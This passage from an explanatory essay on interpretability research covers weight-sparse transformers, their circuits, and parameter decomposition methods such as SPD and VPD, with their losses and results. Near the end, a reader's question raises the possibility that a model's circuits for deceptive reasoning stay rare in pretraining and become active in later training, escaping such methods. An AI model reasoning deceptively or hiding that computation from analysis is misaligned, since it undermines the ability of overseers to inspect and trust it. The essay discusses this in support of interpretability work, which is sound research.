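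A 2026 follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is Likely Computation in Superposition*, removes the leak and scores errors in training by their fourth power instead of their square. If one network makes errors of 0 and 1 on two inputs and another makes an error of 0.75 on both, the squared errors total 1 and 1.13, which favours ignoring one input. The fourth powers total 1 and 0.63, which favours treating both inputs alike. Trained with fourth powers, the 50-neuron network learned to handle all 100 inputs about equally well.

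In the trained network, each input has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that respond strongly to it, and the output layer reads the answer from roughly the same neurons. When the researchers moved one input's activation values onto another input's codeword, the network generally gave the second input as its answer. A network specified by only the codewords and three other numbers has 1.13 times the loss of the trained network. The researchers don't fully understand what the remaining variation in the weights does.

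Sharing neurons between inputs also raises each neuron's density. When codewords have about six neurons, each neuron is used by about a dozen inputs. Each input in this model is positive on 1% of examples, so a neuron responds strongly on about 11% of examples. This is above the usual 10% threshold for a dense latent, even though every function the neuron helps to compute is rarely active.

### Transformers with few connections

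These toy tasks don't show whether language models need dense computation. One way to find out is to train a model that can't use much of it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also keep only the largest quarter of their activations at each point.

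Sparse weights limit the connections between parts, whereas an SAE limits how many parts are active. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that the advantage of sparse weights is that we can be certain the interactions are sparse, with no small interfering weights left over.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

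The complete circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening quote and another distinguishes single quotes from double ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote, then copies the quote type to the end of the string. Another circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to measure how deeply a list is nested. The researchers predicted that long lists would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and they did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, which suggests those models may measure nesting in a similar way.

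Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Increasing the model's size while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the model better, but keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

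Sparse activations seem to reduce performance less than sparse weights do, at least at a small scale. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of a language model that limits the number of active neurons in each layer, varying the width and the limit. Their fitted curve implies that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons overall to keep the loss the same. They also extracted circuits for 15 predictions. The median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach 95% of the model's original probability for the predicted word, and 14 of the 15 needed at most 50.

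### Always-present quantities in sparse models

Even the weight-sparse models contain quantities that are present on every token. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, so heads attend more to recent tokens. Gao and colleagues find these keys understandable, although their values aren't simply on or off. The researchers also give the model one dense part, a table that maps each token directly to scores for the next token. The table is easy to interpret, and because of it the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

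The method for finding circuits can miss such quantities. If a part has nearly the same value throughout a task, freezing it at its average may barely affect performance, so the search will leave it out. The circuit then explains well how the model chooses between the two answers, but not everything the model computes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard, in which every excluded part could take any value it has on ordinary text. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated their main results and presented evidence that the circuits don't match the model's computation.

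Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, delete one nonzero weight at a time, without choosing a task, and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. If the rule is good, restoring the weight where it applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it elsewhere recovers at most 25%.

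| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Dense version of Drori's model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights still fail the test. Some may fail because the test excludes any rule that applies to more than half of all tokens, a limit that keeps rules that always apply from passing trivially. A weight that carries position or confidence and matters on every token therefore can't pass, however well we understand it.

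### From sparse models to ordinary ones

A sparse model shows that some behaviours have a sparse implementation, but a dense model may implement them differently. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activation vectors between them. When they edited a sparse model's representation of the quote type and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output the other kind of quote. A similar edit to the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The bridges show that the two models' representations of these features correspond, but not that their circuits do.

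Computation in ordinary models may also be less dense than it looks. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. If so, some of the apparent density in earlier work came from the units researchers chose to analyze rather than from the models.

### What a proof would need

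Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Failing to find a simple description isn't evidence of this on its own, because the search may have tried to describe the network in terms of the wrong parts. For example, nobody could explain how the neurons in a modular addition network doubled an angle until someone thought to describe the computation as an integral.

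Showing that a computation can be split takes only one good explanation. To show that it can't be split, someone would have to rule out every explanation in some class, by proving that each one is either larger than a stated size or less accurate than a stated tolerance. The result depends on the class. Suppose that 128 evenly spaced neurons share one frequency in a modular addition network:

- If an explanation may only keep or delete neurons, keeping every eighth one leaves an eighth of the signal.
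- If it may also multiply the output weights of the remaining 16 neurons by eight, it reproduces the score to within 4%.
- If it may use trigonometry, it needs no individual neurons at all.

A proof that no explanation works with 16 neurons might hold under only the strictest of these rules. Similarly, whether parity can be split depends on whether intermediate results are allowed.

The class can't include every possible description either. The training program, data and random seed for a modular addition network form a short description that reproduces the network exactly but doesn't explain how it adds. A useful class would have to exclude this description, for example by requiring each part of a description to describe a step that the network carries out and that we can test by intervening on it.

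Counting arguments usually give lower bounds for a family of tasks as a whole, not for each task in it. Most rearrangements of a million items take about 20 million bits to specify, but the one that leaves every item in place can be specified in one sentence. To apply such a bound to a particular trained network, we would have to show that its computation is one of the hard cases.

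## Splitting weights instead of activations

An activation vector changes with every token, but the weights that process it stay fixed after training. An always-present variable can therefore look complicated in the activations even if only a simple part of the weights processes it. Suppose a variable $q$ lies along the unit vector $v$, and a weight matrix contains the piece $uv^{T}$. This piece reads $q$ and writes $q\,u$, whatever the value of $q$. An SAE might describe the variable with two opposite latents or a hundred narrow ones, but the piece that uses it is a single rank-one matrix, so it adds only one part to the explanation even though it is active on every token.

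Parameter decomposition methods split a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with the goal of explaining each token using as few parts as possible.

### From attributions to adversaries

The first of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, 2025), makes every part as large as the whole network. On each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring parts, and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the others. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that APD needs a great deal of memory, that gradients often misjudge importance, and that the method works only if researchers choose nearly the right $k$ in advance.

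Their own method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents instead. For the language model described below, 38,912 whole-network parts would take about 1.1 trillion numbers, while the same number of rank-one subcomponents takes about 121 million. SPD also replaces the gradients with a trained predictor of which subcomponents the network can do without, and tests the predictions by scaling subcomponents down by random amounts.

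SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including a superposition model with an extra identity matrix in the middle. This matrix passes its input on unchanged and is needed for nearly every input to the model. A transcoder could keep splitting such a linear map into narrower latents as its dictionary grew, but SPD used only two subcomponents for a two-dimensional identity matrix, because two rank-one matrices can sum to it.

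Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to text. Their importance predictor also uses the surrounding tokens, because a word's importance can depend on its context. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", for example, the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows. They decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. However, Christensen and Smith warn that because two sentences leave most of the model's weights unused, training can add new computation to those weights.

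*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) scaled the approach up to a small but complete language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the most damaging way to switch subcomponents off.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder:

$$W^l = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta^l.$$

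There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share dimensions through superposition.

Each subcomponent then gets a *causal importance* $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each token. A value of 1 means the subcomponent must stay on, and 0 means switching it off, fully or partly, shouldn't change the model's output. A separate network predicts these values from the model's activations. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and it reads the whole text, including later tokens. Its choice of subcomponents could therefore carry information about the answer. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it would be trivial to get almost perfect output from the chosen subcomponents alone if training rewarded this directly.

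They therefore require much more. Each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is always 1, and if $g_c$ is 0, the mask can take any value. The remainder $\Delta^l$ always has an importance of 0. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every choice of the $r_c$, so any combination of unimportant subcomponents must be removable.

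To see why combinations matter, suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all unimportant subcomponents together could drop both. But removing only one changes the score by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

The requirement also rules out lookup tables. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate piece for every input, plus one piece that makes them all sum to the original weights. This decomposition could reproduce every output with one active piece per input, but also turning on the pieces for other inputs would ruin the output.

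No one can test every combination, so VPD draws some values of $r$ at random and finds others with a second optimiser, the adversary, which adjusts $r$ to make the output as wrong as possible.

### The five losses

Let $D_b(r)$ be the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions on text $b$, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a batch of $B$ texts, the reconstruction losses are

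$$L_{\text{stochastic}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b D_b(r^{\text{random}}), \qquad L_{\text{adversarial}} = \max_r \frac{1}{B}\sum_b D_b(r).$$

The adversary only approximates the maximum.

Two more losses keep the importances low. If the batch has $n$ token positions, let

$$s_c = \sum_{t=1}^{n} |g_{t,c}|^p.$$

During training, $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings $s_c$ closer to a plain count of the positions that need subcomponent $c$. The losses are

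$$L_{\text{importance}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c s_c, \qquad L_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1 + s_c).$$

The last loss keeps the remainder small, where $N$ is the number of weights that VPD decomposes:

$$L_{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,i,j}(\Delta^l_{ij})^2.$$

The total is

$$0.5\,L_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{stochastic}} + 2\times10^{-4}\,L_{\text{importance}} + 10^{-4}\,L_{\text{frequency}} + 10^{7}\,L_{\Delta}.$$

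### What the losses build in

The frequency loss penalises common subcomponents more heavily per use than rare ones. It is meant to separate unrelated circuits that fit into one rank-one matrix. Splitting such a matrix does not lower the importance loss if the circuits are never active together, because one subcomponent is active at a time either way.

With the batch size that Bushnaq and colleagues used, $n$ is 32,768. In units of the importance coefficient, the penalty per use is 8.5 for a subcomponent that every token needs and about 3.5 for one that one token in a thousand needs. Splitting a subcomponent of 50% density into two of 25% each lowers the total penalty from 4.0 to 3.75. This incentive to split is much weaker than that of the squared penalty Smith and colleagues tried on SAEs.

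Bushnaq had criticised that SAE penalty, but he and his colleagues link their own penalty to description length. An error in a subcomponent's weights affects every token that needs that subcomponent, so frequently used subcomponents have to be stored more precisely, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. But they chose the formula largely by trial and error, and they aren't confident it is the best one.

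They also assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. Part of the sparsity in VPD's results therefore comes from the method itself. Two of its losses reward low importance, and raising their coefficients would produce fewer active subcomponents. The low number of active subcomponents is informative only alongside how well the model still works.

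### Results on a small language model

The model has 67 million parameters in four layers. VPD decomposed its 24 weight matrices, excluding the embedding and unembedding, into up to 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were still live, meaning each had an average importance above one in a million. On average, a token needed 205 of these live subcomponents, or 2.1%.

The researchers then left out the remainder and measured the loss under different masks. They also report how much of the original training compute the model had needed to reach the same loss.

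| Subcomponents left on | Cross-entropy loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones fully, others by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the roughly 205 subcomponents with nonzero importance raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The model then performs no better than it did after 12% of its training. The loss also rises steadily as the supposedly unimportant subcomponents go from fully on, to random, to off, so they must contribute something as a group.

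The result depends more strongly on the adversary. The researchers gave it different numbers of optimisation steps and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition somewhat robust to an adversary that takes about 20 steps and not at all robust to one that takes 160. Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can therefore destroy the model's predictions, and the count of 205 holds only for a weak enough adversary.

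But complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add random noise of 0.001 or −0.001 to a score. Most of the noise cancels, so the total is usually around 0.1. An adversary that switches off only the negative contributions raises it to about 5. The researchers don't want to call all these circuits important, so in evaluation they force the adversary to use the same settings for every text in a batch, which stops it from exploiting the noise on one particular input.

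Unlike the transcoders in the comparison, VPD did not use more subcomponents when more were available. About 6,500–7,000 were live whether it was given half, one, two or four times the original number. This time, a subcomponent counted as live if it was active at least once in a million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting, at least on this model.

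The number of subcomponents is stable, but training doesn't always find the same ones. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity between the matched rank-one matrices was 0.01 before training and only 0.28 after. They think there may be a space of equally good decompositions.

VPD also seems less likely than transcoders to learn a substitute for the original computation. The transcoders were trained to preserve the model's final output, with each one receiving the original model's activations as input. When transcoders replaced all the layers of neurons, the best of them raised the loss by only 0.18 under these conditions, but by roughly 3 when each one's input included the errors of earlier ones. VPD raised the loss by 0.32–0.42 in both settings. The transcoders had evidently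 learned something that depended on receiving the original activations, as they had in training.

### Six subcomponents or 150

The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows how much the size of an explanation depends on the standard of faithfulness. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used three different tests to search for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this one prediction.

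| What the prediction must survive | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" under an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off everything else | 6 | Below 0.0005 |
| Switching the others off by random amounts | 14 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two understandable pathways. Four of them detect "princess" and carry the information that she is female to the next token, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With everything else off, the six subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. They also work for "The lady lost".

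The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they don't explain why the full model produces it. The model also contains pathways that make other words more likely, and the six don't suppress them. When the adversary switches some of these pathways on, the probability of "her" drops almost to zero. The larger set apparently includes subcomponents that suppress the competing pathways, but it is still incomplete, because even with 150 subcomponents the adversary lowers the probability below its original value.

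The small set also omits a mechanism that is almost always active. In the larger set, attention in layer 3 moves the information from "princess" to "lost", using query and key subcomponents that nearly every token needs. The small set's six subcomponents include no query or key subcomponents. Christensen and Smith point out about their own circuits that when a head has no active query or key subcomponents, all its attention scores are zero, so it attends equally to every available token. In a prompt this short, equal attention still picks up plenty of information from "princess". In a long text, it would be spread over hundreds of tokens, and the six subcomponents would probably fail.

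Neither 6 nor 150 is the true size of the computation. A stronger adversary would probably require more than 150, and at some point it would only be exploiting noise. Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring enough to cover the changes someone might actually make when studying or editing the model.

### A mechanism that is almost always on

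One of the clearest mechanisms VPD found is active nearly all the time. In layer 1, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Together they make attention heads attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one.

Attention scores are easy to divide between such pairs. If the query subcomponent is $u_q v_q^{T}$ and the key subcomponent is $u_k v_k^{T}$, their contribution to the score between a token with activation vector $x$ and an earlier one with vector $y$ is

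$$(v_q\cdot x)\,\big(u_q^{T}R_\tau u_k\big)\,(v_k\cdot y),$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation that RoPE applies for a distance of $\tau$ tokens. (In each head, $u_q$ and $u_k$ contain only that head's entries.) The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. For this pair, it is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at long ones, in several heads at once. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent in the layer made no distinguishable difference.

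Each of the two contains 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 in the matrix it comes from. Distance between tokens matters on every input, but this use of it takes only two small pieces, which we can study separately from the rest of the layer. The same always-active query subcomponent also works with another key subcomponent, which responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks and is important on only 16% of tokens. That pair is strongest at longer distances and makes heads attend to the most recent boundary in the text.

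The researchers warn that their decomposition of layer 1 may be somewhat pathological, since its neuron subcomponents interact unusually often. They estimated these interactions from how often two subcomponents are active together and how much they feed the same neurons. In layer 0, many of the strong interactions are within groups of related subcomponents or involve a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. This pattern resembles the interaction matrix of one of Simon's nearly decomposable systems, with a full row and column added for each widely shared variable. The measure is crude and doesn't show how much an interaction affects the output.

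### Mechanisms that are always on together

When the researchers presented VPD online, a reader asked whether it depends on each part mattering for only a small share of tokens. The reader worried that the most important circuits might be useful on many tokens. For example, circuits for deceptive reasoning could be fairly rare during pretraining but much more active in later training.

One of the researchers pointed out that VPD found the previous-token pair even though nearly every token needs it. But the researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if every token needed all of them. In theory, VPD should separate circuits that are very common but not universal, because doing so lowers the training loss, but the researcher didn't know whether this would happen in practice.

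The formulas show where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a matrix contains two mechanisms, $u_1v_1^{T}$ and $u_2v_2^{T}$, and every token needs both. Their masks are then always 1, so only their sum affects the output. Many other pairs have the same sum. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

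All four matrices have rank one. Both pairs leave the same remainder and still work under the same masks, and every subcomponent in them has an importance of 1 on every token. Each of the five losses is therefore the same for both pairs, so training can't favour the true pair.

This already happened in a toy model. When SPD decomposed the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs also used in the research on compressed computation, it split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that are always active together. Bushnaq and colleagues write that these "need not align with any particular basis". They treat all 50 as one large part, which is reasonable there because they know how the model works. In a language model, we wouldn't know whether such a group was one mechanism or several.

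The previous-token pair avoids this problem because its two members are in different matrices, so there is no shared sum to divide between them.

As with SAE latents in a dense subspace, the result depends on how often tokens need one mechanism without the other. Suppose a matrix contains two mechanisms, and each token needs each one independently with probability $p$. The true pair then has an average of $2p$ active subcomponents per token, while both members of a mixed pair are active whenever a token needs either mechanism.

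| Share of tokens that need each mechanism | Average active, true pair | Average active, mixed pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The difference equals the share of tokens that need one mechanism and not the other. The importance loss has no other signal for separating them, and at 99% this signal is so weak that imperfect training could easily miss it. Rare mechanisms have the same problem if they always occur together, because the difference is zero when both are needed on the same 1% of tokens.

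Grouping subcomponents afterwards doesn't help. Bushnaq and colleagues also propose a clustering method that merges subcomponents if they are usually important on the same tokens. But any two subcomponents that are each important on 97% of tokens will nearly always coincide, even if they are unrelated. With about 10,000 subcomponents, a setting just loose enough to merge two equally common subcomponents that coincide half the time would merge these too.

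Separating such mechanisms would take another signal, possibly how strongly each one acts, since always-present variables such as position and confidence can vary separately. If two variables are statistically independent and at most one is normally distributed, only one pair of directions recovers them as independent quantities, apart from their scale and order. VPD mostly treats importance as all or nothing, so it ignores this information, but the VPD paper suggests a change that might recover some of it: replacing importance with a graded scale of how soon we could drop each subcomponent as we simplify an explanation.

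The connections to other parts of the network could also help. Suppose one always-active query mechanism works only with keys for recent tokens and another only with keys for punctuation. Mixing the two would leave the attention scores unchanged but connect both mixtures to both kinds of key, so we could choose the pair with the fewest strong connections. Bushnaq and colleagues already calculate these connections from the weights, but only to interpret subcomponents, not to find them.

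Researchers could also write artificial inputs on which the model needs only one of the mechanisms, but they would need some idea of what the mechanisms do. If two mechanisms always act together, vary in strength together and connect to the same later parts of the network, none of these signals would separate them, and it isn't clear what it would mean to call them two mechanisms instead of one.
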